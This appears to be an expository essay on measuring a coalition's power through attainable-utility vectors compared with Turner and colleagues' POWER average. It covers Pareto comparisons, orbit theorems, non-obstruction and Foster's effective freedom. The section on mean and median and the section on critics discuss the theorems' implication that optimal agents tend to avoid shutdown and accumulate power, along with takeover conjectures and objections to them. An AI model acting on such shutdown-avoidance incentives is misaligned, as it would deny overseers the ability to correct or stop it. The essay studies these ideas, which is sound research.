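# Measuring a coalition's power by what each member could attain, compared with averaging over goals

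## What does it mean to measure a coalition's power member by member?

A coalition is a finite group of members who choose together and who each have one fixed goal. The members may be people, firms, states, or parts of a single agent, such as the different things one person wants from a career. A coalition's power is its ability to get what its members want, which is hard to measure because they want different things. A purchase that greatly helps one member's goal may do nothing for another's, or set it back.

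Philosophers disagree about what power is. The dispositional view, a prominent one, defines it as the ability to achieve a range of goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) builds a mathematical theory on this view. Its measure, called POWER, is essentially an average over goals of how well an agent could do. An average gives one number per situation, so any two situations can be compared. The alternative is to list a value for each member and compare the lists entry by entry. This keeps information that is lost in averaging, but many comparisons are inconclusive.

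### Plans, goals and attainable utility

An *outcome* describes how things turn out in every respect that any member cares about. A *plan* is a rule for what the coalition will do in each circumstance it may meet. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards, a plan is usually called a *policy*. Each member's goal is expressed as a *utility function*, which assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that serve the goal better.

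A plan rarely leads to one certain outcome, so its worth to a member is its *expected utility*, the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability under the plan. *Expected Utility Maximization*, by Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, discusses the rule of always choosing the option with the highest expected utility as a theory of how to decide under uncertainty. Measuring power requires less, because expected utility is only used to score how good a plan is for one goal.

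Suppose, for example, that a farm cooperative has three members: a grain grower, a cattle keeper, and a member who cares only about the birds on the farm's marsh. The grower's utility is the harvest in wagonloads, and wet and dry years are equally likely. Sowing wheat on every field brings in 14 wagonloads in a dry year and 6 in a wet one, for an expected utility of 10. Sowing barley brings in 9 either way, and turning the fields over to pasture brings in none. If these are the only plans available, the highest expected utility the cooperative could achieve for the grower is 10, by sowing wheat.

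That figure is the grower's *attainable utility*, the highest expected utility for one goal that any available plan would give if the coalition chose the plan for that goal alone. In symbols, let Π(s) be the set of plans available in situation s, and let EUᵢ(π, s) be the expected utility for member i if the coalition follows plan π from s. Then

Vᵢ(s) = max over π in Π(s) of EUᵢ(π, s).

The *attainable-utility vector* is the list of these numbers for all n members, (V₁(s), …, Vₙ(s)). Each entry, or coordinate, is a separate maximum over the same set of plans. The pasture plan is worthless to the grower but may well be the one that determines the cattle keeper's entry.

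In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues formalize this for decisions made over time. Their model has finitely many states and actions, and a plan picks one action in each state. A reward function gives the worth of each state for some goal, and a discount rate makes later rewards count for less. The value of a plan is its expected total discounted reward. The optimal value is the highest value of any plan, and some plan always achieves it because there are finitely many plans.

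The model also separates the situation from the goal. Each plan can be summarised by how much discounted time it spends in each state, and its value for a goal is that time multiplied by the state's reward, summed over the states. The set of available summaries is the same for every goal, so members who want different things choose from the same set but prefer different options.

The grower's 10 is what the grower could attain if the whole farm, with all its fields, labour and money, served only the goal of growing grain. It is not what the grower could attain alone on a third of the land. Nor is it a forecast, so it holds even if the cooperative never runs the farm for grain. The best plan for grain is unlikely to be the best plan for birds, so there may be no single plan that delivers all three entries together.

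Informally, attainable utility is "how well we can get what we want", a phrase from the discussion under the blog post *Attainable Utility Theory*. One reader there gave the example of a taxi driver who learns where the passenger wants to go. This changes the driver's route, but it doesn't change the driver's attainable utility if the driver likes all destinations equally. The reader also objected that "how well" presupposes a quantity, whereas some changes to a life make it neither better nor worse. The same objection applies to the vector, which lists the members separately but still uses a single number to represent everything each member cares about.

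### Where the phrase comes from

Alexander Matt Turner, an AI researcher who posts online as TurnTrout, coined the term "attainable utility." In *Reframing Impact*, a sequence of posts, he argues that an event seems like a big deal to someone when it changes how well that person can get what they want (TurnTrout, 2019).

The phrase is a little older than the sequence. It appears in the abstract of the first version of *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, dated 26 February 2019. In that paper, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli wanted to stop a robot with a badly specified reward from doing irreversible damage. Their method penalises the robot for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. To compute the penalty, they represent each situation by a list of attainable utilities, one per goal. This list is the attainable-utility vector, though the paper doesn't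 use that name. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls the same list an "attainable-utility profile".

A coalition's goals are fixed in advance and each belongs to a member, whereas the extra goals on the robot's list in the 2019 experiments belonged to nobody. Those goals were random reward functions, 30 by default, that carried no information about the goal the designers should have written down. If one of them becomes harder to pursue, little follows from that alone, but if the third entry of the farm's vector falls, a member has grounds for complaint.

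### What an acquisition does to the vector

An *acquisition* is an act that gains resources or options, and its effect is the difference between performing it and declining to perform it. A member's entry after an acquisition is the utility that member could attain if the coalition performed the act and from then on followed the best plan for that member. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the Q-value. A 2021 interview with Turner on the AI-safety podcast AXRP explains it as how well you can achieve your goal if you take a given action in a given state. If the act could have several outcomes, the entry is the probability-weighted average of the attainable utilities that would follow.

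The comparison is with declining to act, rather than with how things stood beforehand, because things change anyway. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues point out that measuring from the starting state can penalise an agent for the movement of a clock's hands, so they compare each act with doing nothing at the same moment. If the farm's marsh were drying out by itself, a before-and-after comparison would count the birds' loss against whatever the cooperative bought that year. The method needs a do-nothing option, and Turner concedes in the AXRP interview that some settings have none, such as a path that keeps forking where the agent can only move forward. The problem hardly arises for a cooperative considering a purchase, since it can choose not to buy the truck.

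The farm starts at (10, 10, 10), in the order grain, cattle, birds. The members can choose one of three acquisitions, or decline them all and stay at (10, 10, 10). Buying a truck gives (12, 11, 10), because the harvest comes in before the rain and the cattle reach better markets, while the birds are no better or worse off. Draining part of the marsh opens up rich new land and gives (19, 16, 4). Draining all of it gives (20, 18, 2). When part of the marsh is drained, the last entry falls from 10 to 4 because even a farm run only for birds could then bring their member no more than 4, not because the farm is predicted to neglect its birds.

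There are three common ways to compare such vectors. In the *Pareto order*, one vector ranks above another if no entry is lower and at least one is higher. If neither of two different vectors ranks above the other, they are unranked. The *arithmetic average* is the weighted sum of the entries, with weights that add to one. The *geometric average* raises each entry to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, which ranks vectors in the same order as the weighted average of their entries' logarithms. With three members and equal weights, the truck's geometric average is the cube root of 1,320 (12 × 11 × 10), or about 10.97.

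| Choice | Grain | Cattle | Birds | Arithmetic average | Geometric average | Pareto order, against declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline everything | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | – |
| Buy a truck | 12 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10.97 | above |
| Drain part of the marsh | 19 | 16 | 4 | 13 | 10.67 | unranked |
| Drain all of the marsh | 20 | 18 | 2 | 13.33 | 8.96 | unranked |

Only the truck ranks above the starting vector in the Pareto order. Both drainage schemes lower the birds' entry and raise the other two, so neither ranks above or below the start. The truck and the start are the only ranked pair among the four vectors. The unranked pairs can't be treated as ties, because then the truck would tie with full drainage and full drainage with the start, which would make the truck tie with the start even though it ranks above it.

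Full drainage has the highest arithmetic average. Compared with declining, the grower gains 10, the cattle keeper gains 8 and the bird member loses 8. The net gain of 10, spread over three members, raises the average by 3.33. The last step, from partial to full drainage, also raises the average, because it adds 1 for grain and 2 for cattle and takes 2 from the birds.

The geometric average ranks full drainage last, below doing nothing, because it responds to proportional changes. Going from partial to full drainage halves the birds' entry while raising the grain entry by about 5 per cent and the cattle entry by 12.5 per cent. Still, the geometric average doesn't give the bird member a veto. Partial drainage removes more than half of what the farm could do for the birds, yet it scores 10.67, higher than doing nothing.

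The three comparisons also require different information about the members' utilities. The Pareto order requires only knowing, for each member separately, which of two entries is higher. The arithmetic average also requires a way to convert between members' units, which a utility function does not provide. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the size of an attainable utility can be arbitrary, because stretching or shifting a goal's rewards leaves the best policy for it unchanged. One of their remedies, for positive rewards, is to divide the penalty by the sum of all the utilities attainable after doing nothing. This sets the overall scale but does not determine how much each goal should count relative to the others.

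The geometric average doesn't need a common unit, because doubling every figure for the birds would double the product for all four choices and leave their order unchanged. But it does need positive entries and a meaningful *zero point*, the outcome for each member that counts as utility zero, such as what the member gets if the coalition breaks down. The farm's figures assume both a common unit and a zero point. We still have to explain why the three measures give different results and when a real coalition meets the assumptions each one needs.

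## How is power defined as an average over goals, and what do its theorems show?

The farm's members could compare vectors because they knew whose goals were at stake. When nobody knows that in advance, one can instead average over all the goals a situation might have to serve. Turner and colleagues define POWER as such an average and prove that some situations give more of it than others for "most" probability distributions over goals. How much a coalition can learn from these theorems depends on the technical meaning of "most".

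### From average optimal value to POWER

The optimal value of a state s under a reward function R, written V*_R(s, γ), is the largest total discounted reward that any plan can collect starting from s. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. The *average optimal value* of s is the expectation of V*_R(s, γ) when R is drawn at random from a probability distribution D.

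The average optimal value takes the maximum for each goal before averaging over goals, so if D gives each of the farm's three goals probability 1/3, it equals the mean of the entries in the attainable-utility vector.

Turner and colleagues see two faults in this quantity as a measure of power. It includes the reward of the state the agent already occupies, which no plan can change. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ). Their definition corrects both:

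POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)], with R drawn from D.

Subtracting R(s) leaves only the rewards from the next step onwards. Their weights, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ divides by that sum and gives a weighted average reward per step, on the same scale as the rewards. At a given discount rate, the rescaling never changes which of two states ranks higher, but the subtraction can. For example, a farm that has a record harvest today but will be permanently ruined by a flood tomorrow may have a high average optimal value, but its POWER is low because today's harvest is not counted.

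Reversible steps barely change a patient agent's POWER. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at a discount rate of 0.99. The bound also holds for a distribution that puts all its probability on one member's goal. So an act that a patient coalition can undo with certainty in one step barely changes any member's entry, measured per step.

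### A small environment

Turner and colleagues illustrate the measure with an environment of eight states. From the start state, the agent can go left, go right, or enter a terminal state and stay there forever. Each side has an entry state, a lower state and an upper state. On the left, the agent can stay in the lower state or move up, but from the upper state it must move back down. On the right, it can stay in either the lower or the upper state and move freely between them.

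Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In the terminal state the agent has no choice and collects the same reward forever. The average reward is 1/2, so the terminal state has POWER 1/2.

From the lower right state, the agent can spend every future step in whichever of two states has the higher reward. The larger of two uniform draws is below x only if both are, which has probability x², so it averages 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The lower right state therefore has POWER 2/3, whatever the discount rate. In general, the best of n such draws averages n/(n + 1).

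The lower left state falls between these. If its own reward is the higher of the two on that side, the agent stays. Otherwise the agent moves up, has to come back down, and keeps alternating. Either way, it gets the higher of the two rewards on odd steps, which averages 2/3, and the lower state's reward on even steps, which averages 1/2. Each even step has γ times the weight of the odd step before it, so the POWER of the lower left state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This is about 0.61 when γ is 0.5, and it falls towards 7/12, about 0.58, as γ approaches 1.

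This ranking depends on the uniform distribution. If the distribution instead has only one possible goal, which gives reward 1 in the terminal state and 0 everywhere else, the terminal state has POWER 1, the highest possible. The lower left and lower right states have POWER 0 because the agent can't reach the terminal state from either of them, so the extra options on the right add no POWER.

### Orbits and the "most" relation

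Turner and colleagues compare each distribution with its own rearrangements. They do not claim that the right side ranks higher under every distribution, since a suitable distribution can rank the terminal state first.

The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that can be made by shuffling which states receive which rewards. In the eight-state environment, a goal that rewards a single state has an orbit of eight goals, one for each state. A goal that gives every state a different reward has an orbit of 40,320 goals. A distribution over goals also has an orbit, which is the set of distributions made by applying each shuffle to every goal in the original distribution.

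The POWER of state s and the POWER of state s′ both depend on the distribution. For two such quantities, the first is at least the second "for most distributions" if, in every orbit, at least as many distributions make the first strictly larger as make it strictly smaller. Each distribution in an orbit counts once.

The main theorem about POWER gives a condition under which state s has at least as much POWER as state s′ for most distributions. Each plan is summarized by the discounted time it spends in each state, and the condition is that the set of summaries at s contains a *copy* of the set at s′. This means that swapping some pairs of states turns every summary at s′ into a summary at s, except for those that are never the single best choice for any goal. The rewards must be bounded so that the expectation exists, according to a clarification under the blog post *Alex Turner’s Research,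 Comprehensive Information Gathering*.

The options from the lower right state include a copy of those from the lower left. Swapping the two lower states with each other, and the two upper states with each other, turns "stay in the lower left" into "stay in the lower right" and "alternate on the left" into "alternate on the right", both of which are possible. The right also has the option to move up and stay there, which has no counterpart on the left.

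The proof pairs up goals. Let R be a goal that does better from the lower left state, and let R′ be the same goal after the swap. Write P for the POWER of a state when only one goal is possible. Then

P for R′ from the right ≥ P for R from the left > P for R from the right ≥ P for R′ from the left.

The two outer inequalities hold because the right contains a copy of everything on the left, and the middle one is the assumption about R. So R′ does better from the right. Swapping twice restores the original goal, so no two goals share a partner. The goals that favour the left therefore can't outnumber those that favour the right. The argument for distributions with many possible goals has the same form.

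### A coalition whose goals form an orbit

Turner and colleagues describe the relation as a vote among the elements of an orbit. The vote can be literal in a coalition with exactly one member for every goal in an orbit, if each member votes for the state from which the coalition could do more for that member's goal. The state with more options can't lose this vote, but it can tie. For example, if each of eight members cares about a different one of the eight states, two favour the lower left state, two favour the lower right, and the other four can get nothing from either.

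A larger orbit breaks the tie. Each member now cares about a different pair of the eight states and receives reward 1 whenever the coalition is in either of them. There are 28 such pairs, so this coalition has 28 members. From the two states under comparison, the coalition cannot reach either entry state, the start, or the terminal state.

| The member's two states | Members | Favours |
|---|---|---|
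| Both lower and upper left | 1 | Left |
| One of those two, and one out of reach | 8 | Left |
| Both lower and upper right | 1 | Right |
| One of those two, and one out of reach | 8 | Right |
| Upper left, and lower or upper right | 2 | Right |
| Lower left, and lower or upper right | 2 | Neither |
| Two out of reach | 6 | Neither |

The right wins by 11 votes to 9. The two deciding votes come from members who could be satisfied at every step on the right but only at every other step on the left. At a discount rate of 0.5, the mean entry is also higher on the right, at 13/28 compared with 11/28 on the left.

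Nine of the 28 members would still lose from a move from the left state to the right one. The Pareto order does not rank the two states, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that it would. A copy of the left-hand options is worth as much as the originals to someone who doesn't care which states are which, but these members do care, and a copy on the right is worth nothing to the member whose two states are both on the left.

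Two majorities of this kind also don't guarantee that most members satisfy both comparisons. Of the 28 members, 22 do at least as well from the lower left state as from the terminal state, and 19 do at least as well from the lower right state as from the lower left. Only 14 satisfy both. Turner and colleagues likewise warn in a footnote that the goals that make up the majority in one comparison need not be the same as those in the next.

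The majority grows as the gap in options widens. Suppose one state lets the coalition settle in any of 1,000 places and the other is a terminal state. If 1,001 members each want a different one of these 1,001 places, 1,000 favour the first state and one favours the second. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports a similar general result for a wider class of decision-makers, that the proportion of goals or other settings that lead to power-seeking increases with the amount of power at stake. A larger proportion still does not protect the one member who wants the terminal state.

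Few actual coalitions have goals that form an orbit. The farm's three members want grain, cattle and birds, and no other members hold the thousands of permutations of those goals. When the goals don't form an orbit, the theorem doesn't limit how the members divide. For example, the nine members who favour the left could form their own coalition, which would unanimously favour the state with fewer options. A coalition doesn't need the theorem to find out how its members divide, because it can compute the vector once it knows their goals.

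### Mean and median

The theorems also cover choices between actions. An action's *optimality probability* is the chance that, for a goal drawn from D, some best plan begins with that action. Under further conditions on which states each action can lead to, the action that keeps more options open tends to lead to higher POWER and to be optimal, where "tends" again refers to orbits.

The theorems drew attention from people worried about AI because they imply that, for most goals in the orbit sense, an agent maximising long-run average reward does best by avoiding being switched off. Designers often model switching off as a terminal state, and such agents tend to end up somewhere other than any given terminal state. In the video game Pac-Man, the ghosts can force the player into a single game-over state, while a surviving player can reach thousands of repeating patterns of play. Staying alive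 is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

However, the action that leads to a state with higher POWER can be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to a state with POWER 2/3, with rewards again uniform and γ at its limit of 1. Going north has an optimality probability of only 1/3, against 2/3 for going north-east. The agent can settle in any of three places from the northern state and in two of those same places from the north-eastern state, so the POWER figures are the averages of the best of three draws and the best of two. The best place is one of the shared two with probability 2/3, and in that case going north first is a longer route to it.

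They describe POWER as a function of mean optimal value and optimality probability as a measure of the "median". The mean depends on the size of each gain or loss, while optimality probability depends on how many goals favour each action, not on how strongly they favour it. The same difference arises for a fixed coalition. If the farm could flood two of its fields and move from (10, 10, 10) to (9, 9, 18), the mean would rise from 10 to 12, but two of the three members would lose and the median would fall from 10 to 9. Saying that an acquisition "raises power" therefore doesn't specify whether the mean or the median rose.

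### Agents that miss the best plan

Both POWER and attainable utility assume that the agent finds the best plan. Turner and colleagues point out that this assumption can give odd results. For example, one of the reader's possible plans is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to conclude that the reader has the power to win the lottery.

Their remedy is to replace the best possible plan for each goal with the best plan the agent knows about. They imagine an agent that could settle in any of five final states, two of which it can reach only by picking one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has POWER 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once the agent has learned how to reach the three easy states, and to 5/6 only if it knows how to reach all five. The same correction applies to a coalition if its set of available plans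 excludes any plan it has no realistic chance of finding. Learning then raises members' entries even if the coalition acquires nothing else.

Optimality is not essential to the theorems. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli derive similar tendencies for a range of decision procedures, some of them far from optimal. These procedures are all *retargetable*, meaning that changing a setting, such as the reward function, redirects the behaviour towards different outcomes. The pairing argument requires little more than retargetability, since its central step is to exchange one goal for another.

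### What critics dispute

Turner and colleagues warn that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power, but they conjecture that optimal plans tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that the theorems give this conjecture little support.

One of his objections is that the permutations must represent goals that designers or circumstances could have given the agent instead. An agent that is unsure of its rewards already has that uncertainty built into D and acts on D alone, so the number of permuted versions of D that favour another action does not affect what it does. Counting the permutations is then informative only if people assign goals with little regard to what the goals are. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, acknowledging that some elements of an orbit may be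 more likely than others in practice. They reply that it may still be hard to specify a goal that creates no bad incentive to seek power.

The first half of Thorstad's objection is enough for a coalition with fixed goals. Nobody holds the other goals in the orbit, so a majority among them gives no actual member a reason to accept a loss.

Thorstad also objects to counting states. His example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state corresponds to something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains copies of both the left and the right side, and the theorems favour entering it. If a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like being switched off, then counting states was a poor guide. If it would not, designers could remove the danger by offering it a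 Dreamland.

Under the uniform distribution, splitting Dreamland into 99 states gives it a POWER of 0.99, far above the 2/3 of the lower right state, even though the 99 states only subdivide one dull outcome. POWER rises because each new state gets its own independent reward. A coalition's attainable-utility vector doesn't have this weakness. If no member cares which of the 99 states the agent is in, the split doesn't change any entry of the vector, or any weighted average of the entries.

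The newest version of the criticism, Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that some things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. The third is that they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

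In Turner and colleagues' model, the first two claims coincide, because an optimal plan includes whatever serves its one reward function, and any scruples would have to be part of that function. How common such scruples will be among the agents people build is an empirical question that counting permutations cannot settle. The bank example also applies to coalitions. An acquisition may raise every entry in the vector, and the members may still decide against it for reasons outside the listed goals.

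Turner has since changed his view of this work. In his dissertation, he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. By 2024, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he argued that there was no good evidence that future language models would become an existential threat without anyone prompting them towards a large-scale task. He also thought optimal policies were a misleading way to think about trained systems, because training a system with rewards need not produce one that tries to maximise reward. He regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on power-seeking theorems. These doubts concern what the theorems apply to and don't affect the proofs.

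Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea against Thorstad and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Gallow accepts that some means are useful for most ends but doubts that power is one of them. Tarsney drops the assumption that goals are sums of discounted rewards and uses decision trees with finitely many final outcomes. A random goal assigns utilities to those outcomes, and any assignment is as likely as each of its permutations. This makes explicit an assumption that is unstated in counting over orbits, that ignorance about a goal means treating all its permutations as equally probable.

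Tarsney concludes that there is "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he proves that no notion of power that is useful in this sense can rank all the options an agent might face. In many situations, two options cannot be ranked without real information about what the agent wants. He expects the idea to predict more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. In the limiting case, an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about the best one for its goal, whatever that goal is.

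## How are the average and the member-by-member comparison related?

If an acquisition lowers no member's entry, it doesn't lower the weighted arithmetic average, whatever the weights. Conversely, if no choice of weights makes the average fall, no entry has fallen. The Pareto order, which compares vectors entry by entry, therefore ranks one vector at least as high as another exactly when every weighted average does. When the ranking depends on the weights, the Pareto order leaves the vectors unranked, and choosing particular weights settles the comparison. On the farm, for example, draining the marsh leaves the members' vectors unranked but raises the equal-weight average.

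### The equivalence and its proof

Let v = (v₁, …, vₙ) be the attainable-utility vector if the coalition declines an acquisition, and w = (w₁, …, wₙ) the vector if it goes ahead. The weights p₁, …, pₙ are not negative and add up to one. Then

wᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every member i if and only if p₁w₁ + … + pₙwₙ ≥ p₁v₁ + … + pₙvₙ for every choice of weights.

For the first direction, suppose that no entry falls, so wᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every i. Multiplying each inequality by pᵢ preserves it, because pᵢ is not negative. Adding the n results shows that the average does not fall either.

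For the other direction, suppose that no choice of weights makes the average fall. One permitted choice puts weight 1 on member i and 0 on everyone else. The average is then member i's entry, so wᵢ ≥ vᵢ. Since i can be any member, this holds for all of them.

The result holds even if the average must give every member some positive weight, instead of ignoring all but one. If one member's entry falls, a weight close enough to 1 on that member makes the average fall too, because the other members' gains are finite and their combined weight can be as small as we like. For example, full drainage changes the farm's entries by +10, +8 and, for the birds, −8. With a weight of 0.9 on the birds and 0.05 on each of the others, the average falls by 6.3.

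If one vector ranks above another in the Pareto order, its weighted average is strictly higher whenever every member has positive weight. If some members have zero weight, the two averages may be equal. For example, the truck does nothing for the birds, so an average that puts all its weight on the birds stays at 10.

When the Pareto order doesn't rank two different vectors, one member gains from the acquisition and another loses. Weights concentrated on the member who gains favour the acquisition, while weights concentrated on the member who loses favour declining it. Some intermediate weights make the two choices tie. The result of averaging in every such case therefore depends on the choice of weights.

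The farm's members can see this by varying b, the weight on the birds, while grain and cattle split the remaining weight equally. Compared with declining, the truck then changes the average by 1.5(1 − b), partial drainage by 7.5 − 13.5b, and full drainage by 9 − 17b.

| Weight on the birds | Choice with the highest average |
|---|---|
| Below 3/7 (about 0.43) | Drain all of the marsh |
| Between 3/7 and 1/2 | Drain part of the marsh |
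| Between 1/2 and 1 | Buy a truck |

Full drainage came first in the original comparison because equal weights make b equal to 1/3. Declining everything never comes first alone, because the truck ranks above it in the Pareto order.

The proof also works for an infinite set of goals if a probability distribution over the set replaces the weights and the averages exist. POWER leaves out the present reward and rescales the rest, so each goal's entry needs the same adjustments before the comparison. Turner and colleagues' orbit theorems require agreement only among a majority of the distributions within each orbit, rather than among all distributions.

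### Non-obstruction

Turner uses the goal-by-goal comparison to describe the kind of AI that people would want to switch on. An AI is *non-obstructive* with respect to a set of goals if, for every goal in the set, a person's attainable utility is at least as high with the AI on as with it off. He models this as a game between a person and an AI with a fixed policy. For each goal, he asks how well the person would do if they pursued it.

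Unlike the farm's, the utilities in this test depend on the plan the person would actually follow for each goal, which may not be the best plan available. An AI can therefore fail the test by tricking people into acting against their own goals, even if it leaves all their good options in place.

In one of Turner's examples, a person who leaves the AI off can choose between donuts and dogs. If the AI is on, it chooses instead, and it can also choose pancakes. Suppose there are three possible goals, one for each outcome, and each is worth 1 if its outcome happens and 0 otherwise. In the order pancakes, donuts, dogs, the vector with the AI off is (0, 1, 1). With the AI on, the vector is (1, 0, 0) if it will choose pancakes, (0, 1, 0) if it will choose donuts, and (0, 0, 1) if it will choose dogs.

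All three AIs fail. The pancake-making AI does something the person can't do alone, and it raises the average under any distribution that gives the pancake goal a probability above 1/2. But it is an obstacle to anyone who wants donuts or dogs. An AI that let the person pick among all three outcomes would give (1, 1, 1) and pass. Turner argues that an AI with one fixed policy can still serve many goals if it leaves the person enough control to steer towards whichever goal they have.

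He also notes that a non-obstructive AI doesn't reduce a person's power, meaning their average ability to achieve goals, under any distribution over the set of goals. Conversely, an AI that obstructs even one goal in the set reduces that average under some distribution, such as one that puts all the probability on that goal. An AI is therefore non-obstructive exactly when it doesn't reduce power under any distribution over the set.

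This condition is demanding. It rules out a change that takes 1 unit from one goal and adds 10 units to each of 99 others, but allows one that adds 1 unit to a single goal and leaves the rest unchanged. Turner accepts that the test could allow a small decrease. The equivalence still holds with such a tolerance. No entry falls by more than some amount ε exactly when no weighted average does, and every entry keeps at least 98 per cent of its value exactly when every weighted average does. A modest tolerance would still rule out draining the farm's marsh, because even partial drainage cuts the birds' entry to 40 per cent of its original value.

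*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formally analyses non-obstruction and other conditions for keeping people in control of AI systems. It shows that one of these conditions, *shutdown instructability*, implies that the system shuts down when appropriate, preserves human autonomy and avoids harming its user.

### Effective freedom

Long before Turner, economists made the same comparison to measure how much freedom of choice a *menu*, or set of options, offers to someone who will pick one item from it. A standard measure is the menu's *indirect utility*, the utility of its best option. Adding an option that the person would never choose doesn't change this measure.

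An extra option can matter when a person's preferences are uncertain. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (2010), Foster gives the example of Jill, a new graduate who can become a civil engineer. Being able to teach as well is worth having if at least one of the preferences she might turn out to have ranks teaching above engineering; otherwise it adds nothing.

Foster (1993) turns this into a definition in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, using a collection of preference orderings R₁, …, Rₘ that each rank all the options. Menu A has at least as much *effective freedom* as menu B if, for each ordering in the collection, A contains an option that is at least as good as everything in B. This option may vary with the ordering. A has strictly more effective freedom if, in addition, its best option is strictly better than B's under at least one ordering.

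If uⱼ(A) is the utility of the best option in A under the j-th ordering, the definition compares the vectors (u₁(A), …, uₘ(A)) and (u₁(B), …, uₘ(B)) entry by entry. This is the Pareto order on attainable-utility vectors, with menus in place of sets of plans. Foster notes the parallel with Pareto dominance.

The comparison can rank menus even when the preferences never agree about single options. Foster's example is Kamala, a film fan whose taste depends on the evening. In a dance-loving mood, her utility for a film is its number of dance scenes minus its number of fight scenes, and in a fight-loving mood it is fight scenes minus dance scenes. She ranks four films in the order w, x, y, z in the first mood and in the opposite order in the second, so her two preferences disagree about every pair.

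Nevertheless, Kamala prefers the menu {w, z} to {x, y} in both moods. Dance-loving Kamala can watch w, her favourite, and fight-loving Kamala can watch z. The vectors follow from the utilities Foster gives for w, y and z.

| Menu | Dance-loving mood | Fight-loving mood | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| w and y | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| y and z | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
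| w and z | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| w, y and z | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The three single-film menus all have an average of 0, but they are unranked, and the difference between them matters once Kamala can combine menus. Adding y to w raises the average to 2.5, while adding y to z raises it only to 1.5. She could have predicted both figures from the vectors, but not from the averages alone, because each entry of a combined menu is the larger of the two original entries.

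This result depends on Kamala learning her mood after she chooses a menu but before she picks a film. If she had to pick the film before learning her mood, she couldn't count on both the 5 and the 3 from {w, z}. For choices of that kind, Amartya Sen proposed a stricter ranking, in which A ranks at least as high as B only if a single option in A is at least as good as everything in B under every preference. On Sen's ranking, {w, z} and {x, y} can't be compared.

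### From one preference to all of them

Foster's definition uses only the order in which each preference ranks the options, so it requires no numerical utilities. One can construct suitable numbers by counting, for each preference, how many options are no better than the best one on the menu. With four films, {w, z} scores (4, 4) because it contains the favourite film for each mood. {x, y} scores (3, 3) because the best film it contains for each mood is the second choice.

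Foster also gives each menu A a single score, the number of options in its *effective opportunity set*. An option is in this set if, whichever preference arises, A contains something at least as good. The score for {w, z} is 4, since Kamala would never miss x or y. The score for {x, y} is 2, since she would miss w in one mood and z in the other.

This score is a *partial representation* of the ranking, meaning that a menu with strictly more effective freedom always has a higher score, but the converse can fail. For example, {x, y} scores 2 and {w} scores 1, yet the menus are unranked because Kamala, who loves dance, would rather have w. Counting therefore completes the Pareto order, as averaging does, but by a different rule.

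The collection of preferences determines how many pairs of menus the member-by-member comparison leaves unranked. If the collection contains only one preference, the vector has a single entry, effective freedom is the same as indirect utility, and every pair is ranked. If it contains every logically possible ordering of the options, each option comes first in some ordering, so other options can't make up for a missing one. Menu A then has at least as much effective freedom as menu B only if A contains everything in B. Each menu is also its own effective opportunity set, so Foster's score is the number of options in the menu.

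Pattanaik and Xu had already derived this counting rule in 1990 from three conditions, which Ryan (2012) sets out in *Freedom of Opportunity*. First, all menus with one option offer equal freedom. Second, two different options offer more freedom than either alone. Third, adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they compare. The first and third conditions imply that menus of equal size offer equal freedom, because exchanging one option at a time turns one menu into the other without changing how much freedom it offers. The second and third imply that adding an option to a menu increases the freedom it offers.

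The first condition is reasonable only if nobody knows what the chooser wants. On the farm, it would mean that a coalition that can only turn every field into pasture has as much power as one that can only sow wheat, even though the grower's entry would be zero for pasture and 10 for wheat.

Averaging can lead to the same counting rule. Foster describes a measure, proposed by the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1995, that gives each possible preference a probability pⱼ and scores a menu A by p₁u₁(A) + … + pₘuₘ(A). This score has the same form as the weighted average of attainable utilities and respects the effective-freedom ranking if every probability is positive.

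Suppose that all orderings of N options are equally likely, and that an option's utility is the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. A menu of k options then has an average of (N + 1) × k/(k + 1). The fraction k/(k + 1) is the POWER of a state from which an agent can settle in any of k places with independent uniform rewards. In both cases, only the number of available options matters, because the average treats each one as equally likely to be the best.

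### Preference for flexibility

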